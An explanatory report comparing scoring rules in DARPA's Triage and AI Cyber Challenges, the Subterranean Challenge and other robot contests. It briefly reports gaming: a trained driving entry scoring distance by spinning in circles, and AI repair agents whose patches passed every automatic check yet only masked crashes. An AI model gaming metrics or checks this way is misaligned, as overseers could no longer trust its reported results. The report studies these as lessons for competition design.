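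DART's overall win also depended on how DARPA combined the scores from the two courses. Adding raw points gave more weight to the plane crash, where scores were further apart. If DARPA had divided each score by the best one on that course, as RoboCup Rescue does in its lanes, DART would still have won, but its lead over RoboScout would have shrunk from 16% to less than 6%. If DARPA had added each team's places on the two courses instead, DART (1 + 4), RoboScout (2 + 3) and Coordinated Robotics (4 + 1) would have tied.

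DART's sensors may have worked badly in the dark, but with a single run per course, its poor result on the night course could also have been one bad run. DARPA would have needed several runs on each course to tell these explanations apart.

The prize money was just as sensitive to small differences in score. In the first two years, only self-funded teams that finished in the top five overall could win money. UAS-DTU came fifth and won $150,000. It finished 30 points ahead of Chiron, and a team could earn 33 points for a single casualty by finding them early and assessing them perfectly.

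DARPA's *Advancing the Future of Triage* reports first-year results that varied even more. Each of 11 teams had three runs, and the best two counted. Thirteen of the 33 runs scored zero. Engineering Dynamics had the highest score in the second run, 62, but scored zero in the other two. In that year's virtual competition, by contrast, Coordinated Robotics came first in all six runs, with scores between 359 and 377. Much of the variation in the physical event probably came from robots that failed to work at all.

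DART, RoboScout and Coordinated Robotics took the top three places in both 2024 and 2025. Eight teams entered both events, and if their order in 2025 had been random, the same three would have had a 1 in 56 chance of finishing ahead of the other five. The two years' totals are on different scales (DART scored 92.5 in 2024 and 728 in 2025), so they can't be used to measure how much the robots improved.

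### Four gates for separate skills

For the final, held in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas, DARPA first tested the parts of triage separately in four "gates", which resemble the functionality benchmarks of the European robot leagues. In the last three gates, teams received the casualties' positions beforehand, so a team that searched poorly could still show that it assessed casualties well. A self-funded team without a suitable robot could carry its sensors through these gates by hand.

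| Gate | Task | What earned points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find casualties within 15 minutes | speed and accuracy |
| 2 | sort casualties by urgency within 5 minutes | speed and accuracy |
| 3 | identify injuries, alertness and evacuation priority | accuracy |
| 4 | measure pulse and breathing rate | accuracy |

In Gate 1, DARPA checked the count of found casualties every five seconds. The score was

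100 × Σ (L − 0.5K) / (C × T)

where L is the number of casualties found so far, K the number of false alarms so far, C the number of casualties on the course and T the number of checks. The score could not fall below zero. On a course with 20 casualties, finding one after three minutes earned 4 points and finding one after twelve minutes earned 1. A false alarm after three minutes cost 2 points. Teams could not withdraw a report, and DARPA kept its cap on the number of reports secret.

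Gate 2 applied the same formula to casualties whom the software put in the right category: severe bleeding, breathing trouble, hurt but able to walk, hurt and unable to walk, or dead. Every wrong category carried the same penalty, even though classing a bleeding person as dead is likely to lead to a death and classing a walking person as unable to walk is not.

The accuracy scores in Gates 3 and 4 divided the number of correct answers by the total number of correct, wrong and missing ones. For alertness, evacuation priority and vital signs, a wrong answer therefore lowered the score by the same amount as a missing one. A system that was sure of six answers out of ten could guess the other four without risking a lower score, although a medic would probably prefer to know which four were guesses.

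DARPA also set minimum benchmarks, so that a team could not win a gate prize of $12,500 merely by being the least bad. The winner had to:

- find at least 60% of the casualties in Gate 1, with robots navigating by themselves at least 60% of the time
- classify urgency with 60% accuracy in Gate 2
- assign evacuation priority with 60% accuracy in Gate 3
- get both vital signs right for at least three casualties in Gate 4

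Self-funded teams had to meet three of the four benchmarks to win first prize ($300,000) or second prize ($150,000). Meeting a benchmark was much easier than scoring 60. A team that found 60% of the casualties in the last minute of Gate 1 would have met the benchmark with a score of about 4.

### Medics as part of the system

The grand prize of $1.5 million depended on a different test, the "human–machine teaming" lane. A team could use up to ten drones and ground robots. The drones started searching first. The ground robots joined later, as did the medics, who could enter ten minutes after the start. The medics carried phones on which the team's software showed where casualties were and who needed urgent care. From then on, simulated patients could deteriorate and die, or recover after treatment.

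DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the weights:

| Part of the score | Weight | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties treated | 20% | share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated before they died |
| Rapid location | 25% | how early and accurately machines located casualties |
| Rapid triage | 25% | how early and accurately machines judged their urgency |
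| Evacuation priority | 15% | correct priorities after assessment and treatment |
| Evacuation bonus | 15% | share of seats on the first vehicles given to top-priority casualties |

DARPA tracked the medics' positions and counted a casualty as treated if a medic arrived early enough to treat the injuries. The medics' speed, choice of route and willingness to follow the phone's guidance affected the score, but the quality of their treatment did not.

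Medics also affected more of the score than the 20% for treatment. DARPA judged evacuation priorities by each casualty's state in the last five minutes, and successful treatment could change the correct priority. Teams could let medics send updates to the software, so a medic who forgot to report a treatment might have lost the team points outside the treatment score.

Teams had little time to adjust to some of these rules. The evacuation bonus was still new in the June version of DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), five months before the final.

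### Ten minutes of steering

A team earned 15 extra points in the teaming lane if its robots operated autonomously for at least 60% of the run. In a 25-minute run, operators could therefore steer for up to ten minutes without losing the bonus.

DARPA marked off a zone around the control station and counted any time a supervisor spent inside it as teleoperation, with a minimum of one second per entry. Pilots placed their hand controllers on a table, and touching the table counted too. Referees could check this easily without judging what each operator was doing, but the measure was crude because steering one robot for a minute subtracted as much autonomous time as steering all ten.

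The bonus was large compared with the points for saving lives. Suppose ten casualties will die without treatment. Each one the medics reach in time adds 2 points. A team with 60% autonomy whose medics reach three of them gets 21 points for treatment and autonomy, while a team with 59% autonomy whose medics reach all ten gets 20. This imbalance may have mattered little in practice, since teams could enter the lane only if they had already reached 60% autonomy in every run through Gates 1 to 3.

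In the teaming lane, unlike in the gates, operators could also see the software's assessments and talk to each other without restriction. In the gates and the championship round, DARPA separated the control tent from the launch area and disqualified a run if anyone used the radio to describe the course or the casualties.

### The championship run

DARPA averaged each team's first two runs in every gate and gave the four gates equal weight. The best four teams that met the autonomy requirement and had a working display for medics went on to the semi-final. Each team then had two daytime and two night-time runs in the teaming lane, and DARPA counted its best daytime run and its best night-time run. This prevented a team from reaching the championship on daytime performance alone.

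The two best semi-finalists then had one run each on the championship course, and those runs decided who received $1.5 million and who received $500,000. The 2025 results suggest that the winner of such a final could depend on the course. DART and RoboScout had the two highest totals that year, and DART beat RoboScout by 153 points at the plane crash but lost to it by 55 at night.

Violante reports that RoboScout won the 2026 final with custom-built drones and three Spot robots. In the scenario, a tornado had just struck an open-air market, leaving 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others were walking around asking for help. According to the University of Maryland, RoboScout's software combines observations from the drones and Spot robots into one assessment of each person. The team had come third in 2024 and second in 2025,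 so its win is unlikely to be pure luck, but one run is weak evidence that it was better than the runner-up.

### How many lives the robots saved

Including medics made the score more relevant to a real emergency. Under the 2025 rules, a system could have earned full points for 54 accurate reports even if medics had no time to read them. In the teaming lane, that system would have lost points when medics went to the wrong people first. Derek Paley, who leads RoboScout, says the aim is to help where there are too few medics to look at everybody in the first ten minutes, which is close to what the lane tested.

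However, the score does not measure how much the robots contributed to the result. Suppose one team's medics reach eight of ten dying casualties, but would have reached six without robots. Another team's slower medics reach seven, but would have reached only three without robots. The first team scores higher for treatment, although its robots helped medics reach two more casualties, compared with four for the second team.

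DARPA gave teams at least an hour with the medics before their runs to demonstrate the display. As in the Avatar XPRIZE, a short introduction favours displays that are easy to learn, but it does not make all medics equally fast or equally willing to trust a machine.

The separate parts of the score help somewhat in diagnosing a weak result. If a team does well on rapid location and triage but its medics treat few casualties, the problem is probably the display or the medics. DARPA broke ties using location, triage and evacuation priority and left out the number of casualties treated, so the machines' own reports counted for more in ties.

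DARPA said the lane was meant to explore how far teams could increase the number of lives medics saved. Measuring an increase requires a baseline, but the rules included no runs by medics without robots. Adding four such runs to the semi-final's 16 would have given at least a rough baseline. The medics would have needed a course they had not seen, since they would otherwise remember where the casualties were. Rotating the medics among the teams would also have kept one unusually fast medic from helping the same team every time.

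## The AI Cyber Challenge: a DARPA competition for software agents without human help

DARPA allowed no human help during a scored round of the AI Cyber Challenge, whereas in the Triage Challenge it scored medics as part of the system. Teams built AI agents, which use an AI model and software tools to pursue a task over many steps. The agents had to find and repair security flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Banks, utilities and hospitals depend on this software.

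### Teams locked out of their own systems

Forty-two teams entered the competition, which began in 2023. At the semifinal in August 2024, the top seven won $2 million each and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024). The final's only scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. DARPA announced the winners in August 2025 at DEF CON, a security conference.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the code of all seven finalist systems together with the organisers' records. Some of the researchers belonged to finalist teams, including the winning team, and others worked for the organisers, so they knew the event well but were not neutral.

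The organisers turned 24 real software projects into 48 scored challenges and sent them to the systems in batches. In 16 challenges, a system had to search all the code, and in the other 32 it had to check the effects of one recent change. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the technical report of the finalist Team Atlanta, gives the time limits as 12 hours for a full search and six hours for checking a change.

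A system could submit four things:

- a **finding**, an input that makes the program crash and so proves that the flaw exists
- a **repair**, a change to the code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working
- an **assessment** of whether a flaw report sent by the organisers was true or false
- a **bundle**, which links a finding, a repair and a report that concern the same flaw

Under the *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), each system ran in a cloud account, and DARPA enforced the ban on human help by revoking the team's access to that account when the round opened. Unlike in RoboCup Rescue, referees did not have to watch anyone's hands. The systems could reach the internet only for approved AI models and for material they needed to build the software.

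Teams also had no equivalent of a reset. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's repair software, points out that any failure could stop a system permanently. Among the earlier cases, only the virtual track of the Subterranean Challenge had excluded people so completely.

People could still help beforehand. Teams learned where their systems broke from three unscored exhibition rounds. Five teams also collected sample inputs for well-known programs in advance, much as the Red Team had mapped the desert.

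Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models during the round. Anything a team submitted after exceeding either budget did not count, but no team ran out. Nearly all the money for models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models every team could use. The ranking therefore mainly reflected differences in the teams' *scaffolds*, the software around an AI model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

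### Points for findings, repairs and links

The score for each challenge was

A × (findings + repairs + assessments + bundles)

A finding was worth 2 points, a repair 6 and a correct assessment 1. DARPA multiplied each of these by a time factor, which fell steadily from 1 to 0.5:

0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

Time for an assessment was counted from the arrival of the report. A correct bundle earned half the combined value of its finding and repair, plus 1 to 3 points if it also included the right report. An incorrect bundle lost points.

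A is the accuracy multiplier. If r is the share of a system's submissions in that challenge that were accurate, then

A = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Suppose a system has 12 hours for a challenge with one flaw. It submits a finding after three hours, when the time factor is 0.875, and earns 1.75 points. A working repair after six hours earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Linking the finding to the repair adds half of their combined 6.25 points, or 3.13. The multiplier is 1 because every submission was accurate, so the total is 9.38 points.

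If the repair does not work, it earns nothing and the bundle subtracts half the finding's value, which leaves 0.88 points. Two of the three submissions are then inaccurate, so the multiplier is 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 0.80 and the total is 0.70. The system would have scored 1.75 points if it had submitted only the finding.

Let p be the probability that the repair works. Submitting it with a bundle raises the expected score if

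9.38p + 0.70(1 − p) > 1.75

This is true whenever p is above 12%. DARPA's formula made it worthwhile to submit a repair that would probably fail, whereas the euRathlon rule on underwater valves had discouraged leading teams from acting unless they were almost sure.

The multiplier penalized repeated guessing more, but still mildly. A system that was wrong half the time lost 6% of its points, and one that was wrong 70% of the time lost 24%. Software maintainers would probably judge such a system more harshly, because having to reject one bad repair for every good one takes away much more than 6% of the benefit. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recounts that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its rewards for reported flaws after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers.

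### Planted flaws as ground truth

DARPA needed to know the flaws in advance so it could mark the systems' answers. The organisers wrote most of the final's 63 planted flaws by hand, using historical ones as inspiration, because an AI model may have memorised well-known past flaws and their repairs from its training data. They also prepared their own repairs and inputs that triggered crashes, to check submissions against.

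A system could take a shortcut to the planted flaws by comparing the altered code with the public original. DARPA banned this, along with attempts to recognise the organisers' coding style. Teams had to publish their systems afterwards, which must have made breaches of these rules easier to detect.

Some planted flaws were not very realistic. In curl, the organisers added support for an invented protocol called "totallyfineprotocl", with an error that curl's maintainer calls "rather crude" in *AIxCC curl details* (2025). Zhang and colleagues describe others labelled "flag", which a system simply had to delete. A high score on such flaws is weak evidence that a system can repair the subtle mistakes programmers make.

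DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. The systems had found 54, so the correction raised the share they found from 77% to 86%.

The underlying software also contained real flaws that nobody had planted. Systems earned the same points for finding these if they could prove them with a reproducible crash, so DARPA did not have to know about them beforehand. The organisers reported them privately to the maintainers. A success rate for real flaws cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many the systems missed.

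Repairs were harder to check than findings. *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), by Trail of Bits, a security company that became a finalist, describes early semifinal rules that required teams to submit each repair with their own finding of the flaw. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, DARPA accepted repairs on their own and tested each one against every crashing input that any team or the organisers had produced for that flaw. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this testing encouraged teams to fix the cause of a flaw instead of filtering out one particular input.

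A repair also had to pass the project's own tests, and people reviewed the repairs after the round. The human review was necessary. Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler repair agents on the planted flaws, and experts rejected 38% of one agent's repairs and 46% of the other's, although all had passed every automatic check. Some of the rejected repairs stopped the crash but changed what the program did, and others put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop without correcting its cause.

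### What the seven systems found

Team Atlanta, a partnership of Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori won $1.5 million. The table's points come from Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, and its spending figures come from Kim and colleagues. The three middle columns show points before the accuracy multiplier.

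| Team | Final score | Findings | Repairs | Bundles | Accurate submissions | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.7 | 171.1 | 136.4 | 91% | $103,000 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.5 | 101.2 | 65.3 | 89% | $40,000 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 58.1 | 110.3 | 53.6 | 44% | $32,000 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54.8 | 77.6 | 28.3 | 54% | $75,000 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 95% | $58,000 |
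| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.4 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 89% | $40,000 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 43% | $8,000 |

Together, the seven systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A user who runs only one system should expect less. In the semifinal, teams had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and repaired 15. The final had different software, bigger budgets and newer AI models, and it is unclear how much each contributed to the increase.

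DARPA reported that the systems found 18 real flaws and produced 11 repairs for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects and found that the systems had repaired 12 of them. Every team found at least one real flaw.

DARPA put the average cost at $152 per successful task, meaning a finding, repair, assessment or bundle. At that price, total spending of $359,000 would have paid for about 2,360 successes. But accuracy figures from Zhang and colleagues imply only about 430 correct submissions that counted towards the score. DARPA's average therefore probably includes duplicates. Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 for a single flaw.

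The same figures imply 99 correct repairs, some of them for the same flaws. Total spending divided by 99 is about $3,600 per repair, including the cost of finding the flaw. This may still be cheap compared with human experts, but the figure excludes development costs, for which each team received $100,000 in cloud computing and $150,000 in credit for AI models.

### How a full disk could decide the ranking

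Team Atlanta scored 79% more than the runner-up, but this overstates how much better it was at finding and repairing flaws. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to rival systems that stopped working. Trail of Bits scored little after the third of the round's seven phases, and Theori little after the fourth. A challenge based on Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, probably caused these failures, as its compiled files took up about a terabyte. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory, and the system never recovered.

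In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a team could have repaired such a fault and taken a ten-minute penalty, but in the AI Cyber Challenge nobody could empty a disk or restart a program. This was a fair way to test software meant to run unattended, but it made the score a poor measure of the software's underlying abilities.

It also made the ranking depend on the order of the challenges, which the organisers had not chosen for any purpose. If the Wireshark challenge had come last, Trail of Bits and Theori might have kept scoring almost to the end. The 48 challenges therefore provided much less evidence than 48 independent tests would have, because one early crash could spoil all later results.

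Team Atlanta had prepared for failures by having its system, Atlantis, handle each challenge on separate computers, so a fault in one would not stop the rest. Atlantis ran several programs side by side to search for flaws and had eight different repair agents. Team Atlanta wrote that the long round required "extreme engineering reliability" as well as new ideas. Atlantis still failed silently on every challenge from one Java project.

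42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for repairs because of a bug in the software that submitted its results. It had more points for findings than any team except Team Atlanta, but it came sixth.

### Conventional tools beside language models

All seven systems combined language models with *fuzzing*, an older technique in which a program feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. To see what the language models added, Zhang and colleagues tested fuzzing alone on the planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C code, the language of much basic infrastructure software, but only four of the 23 in Java.

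Six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute these finds mostly to the language models, which were especially useful when a challenge directed them to a recent change in the code.

To test repairs, the researchers gave the crashing inputs to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running an AI model from before the final. It correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws. The researchers concluded that a system that reliably applied such standard techniques could have finished in the top three.

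DARPA's Triage Challenge had no such baseline. The comparison somewhat favors the standard tools, which ran in a laboratory and did not have to handle dozens of challenges at once. But it suggests that the final was mainly a test of covering a lot of ordinary software without breaking down, and less of solving very hard problems.

Teams did not need the most powerful AI models to do well. Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models and had cheaper ones carry out small, well-defined steps. Unspent money earned no points, so Team Atlanta had no reason to economise. It spent more than three times as much as Theori for less than twice the score.

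### Bold and cautious submission

Theori submitted 63 repairs that counted towards its accuracy, and 20 were correct. Shellphish submitted only 11, all correct. It tested each repair with five more minutes of fuzzing and waited at least an hour before submitting. In a six-hour challenge, an hour's delay reduces the six points available for a repair by half a point.

Before the accuracy multiplier, Theori had about twice as many points for repairs as Shellphish. The multiplier took away 16 of Theori's points in total, but Theori was still far ahead. Accuracy alone was therefore not enough to win, although some of Shellphish's low score came from technical faults.

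But without any accuracy penalties, Theori would have finished second, with 227 points to Trail of Bits' 220, and won another $1.5 million. Trail of Bits (2025) attributes its success to accurate repairs and bundles, and the results support this, since all 19 of its bundles were correct. Team Atlanta was similarly careful and submitted a repair only when it had a finding to go with it.

Bundles, which linked a finding to its repair, supplied about a quarter of all the points in the final, but making the link took little extra skill. Most systems generated each repair from a finding, so the match was already known. Of the 99 bundles, 91 were correct, and seven of the eight failures came from a bad repair rather than a wrong link. The bundle score therefore mostly gave systems extra points for producing both a finding and a repair.

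The assessments of flaw reports were also a weak measure. There were only 13 reports, eight true and five false. The best result was ten correct, and a system that called every report true would have got eight.

### After the competition

All seven teams published their systems, as DARPA required. More than six months later, Chin and colleagues found them largely unusable by anyone else. Most relied on the competition's cloud setup, which had since closed down. One system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 cloud computers and 42 terabytes of storage. DARPA had paid for the computing and given no points for running on an ordinary machine, so teams had little reason to build systems that could do so during the competition. Four teams later released simpler versions or instructions for running their systems locally.

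In the slides *OSS-CRS*, Chin (2026) described the published systems as "largely unmaintained". Their developers had archived two, stopped updating three and were still actively developing two.

Chin and colleagues developed OSS-CRS, free software for running and combining such systems without the competition's cloud setup. They adapted Atlantis to it and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects. In April 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, took over OSS-CRS. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that Team Atlanta had by then used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects. Maintainers had fixed nine of these and confirmed eight more, according to OpenSSF.

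These fixes are better evidence of practical value than points for planted flaws, because the maintainers had no stake in the competition. OpenSSF also reports that an expanded version of 42-b3yond-6ug's system found 22 flaws, 12 of them in the Linux kernel and related components. The team's sixth place would have been a poor predictor of this result, but its points for findings had already suggested that its system was good at finding flaws.

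## The competitions compared: what scoring, course and human help rewarded

The driving races take two rows in the table because DARPA changed so many rules for 2007. Every other competition appears under the rules of a single event.

| Competition | What earned points | Price of an intervention | Scored runs behind the ranking | Prior knowledge of the course | What teams visibly built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
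| Desert races, 2004 and 2005 | fastest complete run | banned | 1 | route file two hours before the start | road-finding at speed |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | finish time plus penalties for bad driving | banned, except between missions | 1, in three missions | street map a day or two before, checkpoints five minutes before | driving in light traffic |
| RoboCup Rescue, 2026 | crossings, arm tasks and maps | 1 point instead of 15 for a steered crossing; at least 2 minutes for a touch | 10 short trials, then semi-finals and finals | lanes open to mapping, maze not | rugged robots steered by camera |
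| DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals, 2015 | 1 point for each of 8 tasks | commands free over a poor link; at least 10 minutes for a reset | better of 2 | seven of the eight tasks | supervised autonomy for rehearsed tasks |
| euRathlon, 2015 | mission goals, with credit for autonomy and cooperation | fewer points | 1 | a rough, possibly outdated map | partnerships of land, sea and air robots |
| Subterranean Challenge final, 2021 | 1 point per object located, with at most 45 reports | free for one supervisor; nobody could enter | 1 | hidden until two preliminary runs | fleets that explore out of contact |
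| Triage Challenge final, 2026 | weighted score for locating, assessing and treating casualties | loss of a bonus for steering more than 40% of the run | 1 each for the last two teams | casualties' positions hidden | assessment of injuries from a distance |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | findings, repairs, assessments and links between them | banned | 1 round of 48 challenges | challenges hidden, after three practice rounds | unattended search and repair of software |

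### Finish times, task points, capped counts and composites

A finish time is hard to dispute because it is easy to see whether a vehicle has crossed the line. But it ranks only the robots that finish, and none finished the 2004 desert race. It becomes useful once a good part of the entrants can complete the course.

Awarding points for partial completion also helps distinguish between weaker teams, as in the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals, but it can reward something that only resembles progress. The AI Driving Olympics, a contest for self-driving software on miniature cars, measured distance travelled. *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* (2023) describes an entry, trained by trial and error, that got a high distance score by spinning in a circle. DARPA's tasks were harder to fake because judges could see the results, such as a hole in the plasterboard.

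The Subterranean Challenge scored teams by the number of objects they found and limited how many reports they could submit. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) gives the limit before the final as 40 reports for 20 objects, so a team could find everything even if half its reports were wrong. The final allowed 45 reports for 40 objects, which raised the accuracy needed for a perfect score from 50% to 89%. The new limit still hardly affected weak teams, whereas the accuracy multiplier in the AI Cyber Challenge applied to all teams.

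A weighted composite score lets organisers value a repair above a finding, or a treated patient above a map, but they have to foresee how the parts interact. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, was a contest between programs that attacked and defended software. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that one competitor claimed to have simulated an entry that did nothing, and concluded that it would have come third. Counting all achievements equally, as the European Robotics League did in 2017, also weights each part of the mission, by how many achievements the organisers listed for it.

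Of these methods, a capped count of things judges can check seems to have worked best for ranking teams. It gives weak teams a score above zero, and little depends on a referee's judgment. Its main drawback is that a rope counts as much as a survivor.

### Fixed, altered and hidden courses

A fixed course allows many comparable runs, and it also lets teams rehearse. A hidden course prevents rehearsal, but only until the first run.

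Results from the Subterranean Challenge suggest that a team's ranking depends partly on the course. Explorer, which had practised in a local tourist mine, was the only team to reach double figures in all four runs of the 2019 mine event, according to The Robot Report. It came fourth in the final. CERBERUS, which won the final, had placed sixth of eleven teams in the mine and fifth of ten in the power plant (*CERBERUS*, 2022). The early rankings therefore predicted the final one poorly, but the change of course is only part of the reason, because CERBERUS also had more than a year to improve its robots.

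Altering a course between runs is a low-effort compromise. For trials at a test site in Brisbane, Robinson and colleagues made new passages and dead ends each day with temporary fencing, barriers and barrels, and moved the 16 objects. This kept the general difficulty similar but made the previous day's map unreliable.

The penalty for avoiding an obstacle matters as much as the obstacle's difficulty. A robot that could not climb the stairs lost one point in the Robotics Challenge Finals, whereas in the Subterranean Challenge it missed every object beyond them. This may partly explain why wheeled robots did so well in the first competition and most finalists brought legged robots to the second.

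Organisers can also make an obstacle avoidable after teams have built robots to handle it. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) says that the team designed its robot, Momaro, for more tasks and harder ones, but DARPA reduced both the number and the difficulty shortly before the Finals. Momaro scored seven points without attempting the stairs or the blocks, so its score did not reflect any extra ability the team had built in. Pippine and colleagues advise organisers to settle the rules several months ahead, even if they are imperfect.

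### Four ways of limiting human help

A ban on human help is the simplest rule to enforce. DARPA used one in the driving races, in the virtual track of the Subterranean Challenge and in the AI Cyber Challenge. A ban gives the clearest evidence that a machine can do the job alone, but people then build more of their own knowledge into the machine beforehand, as the Red Team did with its maps. A ban also makes the score depend heavily on trivial faults, since nobody can restart a program or free a stuck wheel.

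In the Robotics Challenge, DARPA degraded the connection between operators and robots to limit human help. This method requires no judgement about who is in control, but it had less effect than DARPA hoped. IHMC, which came second, relied on an operator who placed a virtual valve over the robot's three-dimensional scan and adjusted the positions of the robot's hands. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a dissertation on IHMC's robots, dates the group's autonomous door-opening behaviours to several years after the Finals. IHMC's newer humanoid, Nadia, first went through a door autonomously in June 2023, taking 36 seconds.

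Computerworld's *Separating science fact from science fiction* also reports that many teams at the Finals used little autonomy because they lacked the time and money to develop it. Dennis Hong, whose team came 13th, had planned to rely more on human control. Robots with operators were still faster, despite the blackouts.

In the Subterranean Challenge, DARPA relied on the rock for much of the interference with communications, which was realistic but hard to control. Biggie and colleagues found communications in the final better than they had expected, and their team took advantage of this. Because teams could also drop radio relays, the approach rewarded good radio engineering as well as autonomy.

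A limit on the number of people is harder to get around. At the Robotics Challenge Finals, NimbRo used nine people to control its one robot during different tasks, according to The Robot Report. In the Subterranean final, CSIRO had one supervisor for six robots. NimbRo had 54 times as many people per robot, although its nine were probably not all working at once.

The limit matters much less when only one robot is moving. In an early CERBERUS run, a software bug made a robot keep returning home. The supervisor intervened more and more after 38 minutes, and after 54 minutes gave up on autonomous exploration and set every waypoint by hand. One person had enough time to do this for one robot, but could hardly have done it for six.

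Robinson and colleagues measured how much a supervisor adds, which the challenge itself could not show. In six pairs of 30-minute runs, two expert operators used CSIRO's robots on the same courses, first with full control and then with no control over where the robots went. The robots found 90 of 96 objects when the operators could direct them and 81 when the operators could not, though the 81 seems to include two objects reported after time ran out.

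One pair of runs accounts for most of the gap between the supervised and unaided runs. A narrow passage kept the unaided robots out of part of the course, and they found seven objects, while the supervised team found 14. In the other pairs, the operator made little difference. The robots were tested on their developers' own site, with radio relays already in place, and a person still confirmed each find in the unaided runs. A supervisor would probably help more on an unfamiliar course with more places to get stuck.

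The remaining method is to penalise help in time or points. This lets weaker robots take part, but the organiser has to guess how large the penalty should be. RoboCup Rescue now weights autonomous crossings 15 to 1 over operator-driven ones, because driving over rubble without an operator is slow and often fails. Organisers in Beijing chose a factor of 1.2 for robots running on roads.

### How a factor of 1.2 decided the Beijing half-marathon

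More than 100 teams entered humanoid robots in a half-marathon in Beijing on 19 April 2026. Officials ranked autonomous and remote-controlled robots together but multiplied the remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2. *Who is Winner?* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) gives the example of a 60-minute run counting as 72 minutes.

The factor changed the winner. A robot called Shandian, made by the electronics company Honor, ran autonomously and won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Another Honor robot had finished in 48:19 under remote control, according to Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race* (2026), which cites Chinese state media. Its adjusted time was

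48:19 × 1.2 ≈ 57:59

Without the rule, the robot would have beaten Shandian by 2 minutes and 7 seconds. ANTARA (2026), the Indonesian news agency, reports that second and third place also went to autonomous Honor robots, so the rule kept the robot out of the top three.

Any factor above about 1.044 on remote-controlled times would have given Shandian the win. Under the actual factor of 1.2, a remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to beat it. The raw times suggest that remote steering gave the fastest robots an advantage of only about 4% on this course, though this compares two machines that each ran once. The organisers' factor therefore rewarded autonomy generously among the fastest robots. Slower teams may have had less reason to run autonomously, if their robots were likely to leave the road without an operator.

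About 40% of the robots ran autonomously, which ANTARA attributes to the rule. In the first race, in 2025, operators had to guide the robots throughout, and only six teams finished, all in more than two and a half hours, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

But the robots also became much faster, which the factor can't explain. The 2025 champion's model, Tien Kung, cut its time from 2 hours and 40 minutes to 1 hour and 15 minutes. The field grew from about two dozen teams to over 100, and many used the same few commercial robots. With so much improving at once, more robots would probably have run autonomously under any rule.

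Honor's choices are somewhat better evidence. The company ran robots in both modes, and one with an operator recorded the fastest time. Without the factor, Honor would have had good reason to use an operator for every robot it wanted to win. The rule therefore probably affected how teams ran their robots on the day, but it is less certain that it made them develop better navigation.

### Whether the rules caused what teams built

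*Robots Assembling Machines* (2019), a paper on a factory-robot contest, says that DARPA's driving races "broadly established the research discipline of autonomous driving". Such claims are common and very hard to test, because nobody can observe the same years without the races. It is more informative to look at what teams did after a rule changed, or how the same teams behaved under two different rules.

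The AI Cyber Challenge passes this test most clearly. Zhang and colleagues explain that a duplicate finding did not reduce a system's accuracy score, so all seven systems submitted new findings as soon as possible. Duplicate repairs did carry a penalty, so four of the systems calculated the smallest set of repairs that would cover all the known crashes. The teams, budgets and AI models were the same for findings and repairs, so the scoring rule is by far the most likely cause of the difference in behavior.

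In the final, DARPA also changed the rules to accept repairs without a finding. Three of the seven finalists had software that tried to repair suspected flaws it could not yet trigger, and such repairs would have earned nothing under the earlier rule. The teams were cautious about submitting them. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes, and Lacrosse's waited until half an hour before the deadline.

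Two cases pass because the teams themselves explained a particular change. KAIST explained its use of wheels, and MIT and Cornell explained how they tuned their cars for the Urban Challenge's qualifying test. In both competitions, the course influenced the engineers more than the points did.

The two tracks of the Subterranean Challenge are weaker evidence that rules influenced what teams built. Teams in the physical track built interfaces for a human supervisor. Teams in the virtual track did not, but that track banned supervisors, so an interface would have been useless. The rules determined what was worth building but may have had little influence on how well teams built it. Most teams also entered only one track, which makes the two harder to compare.

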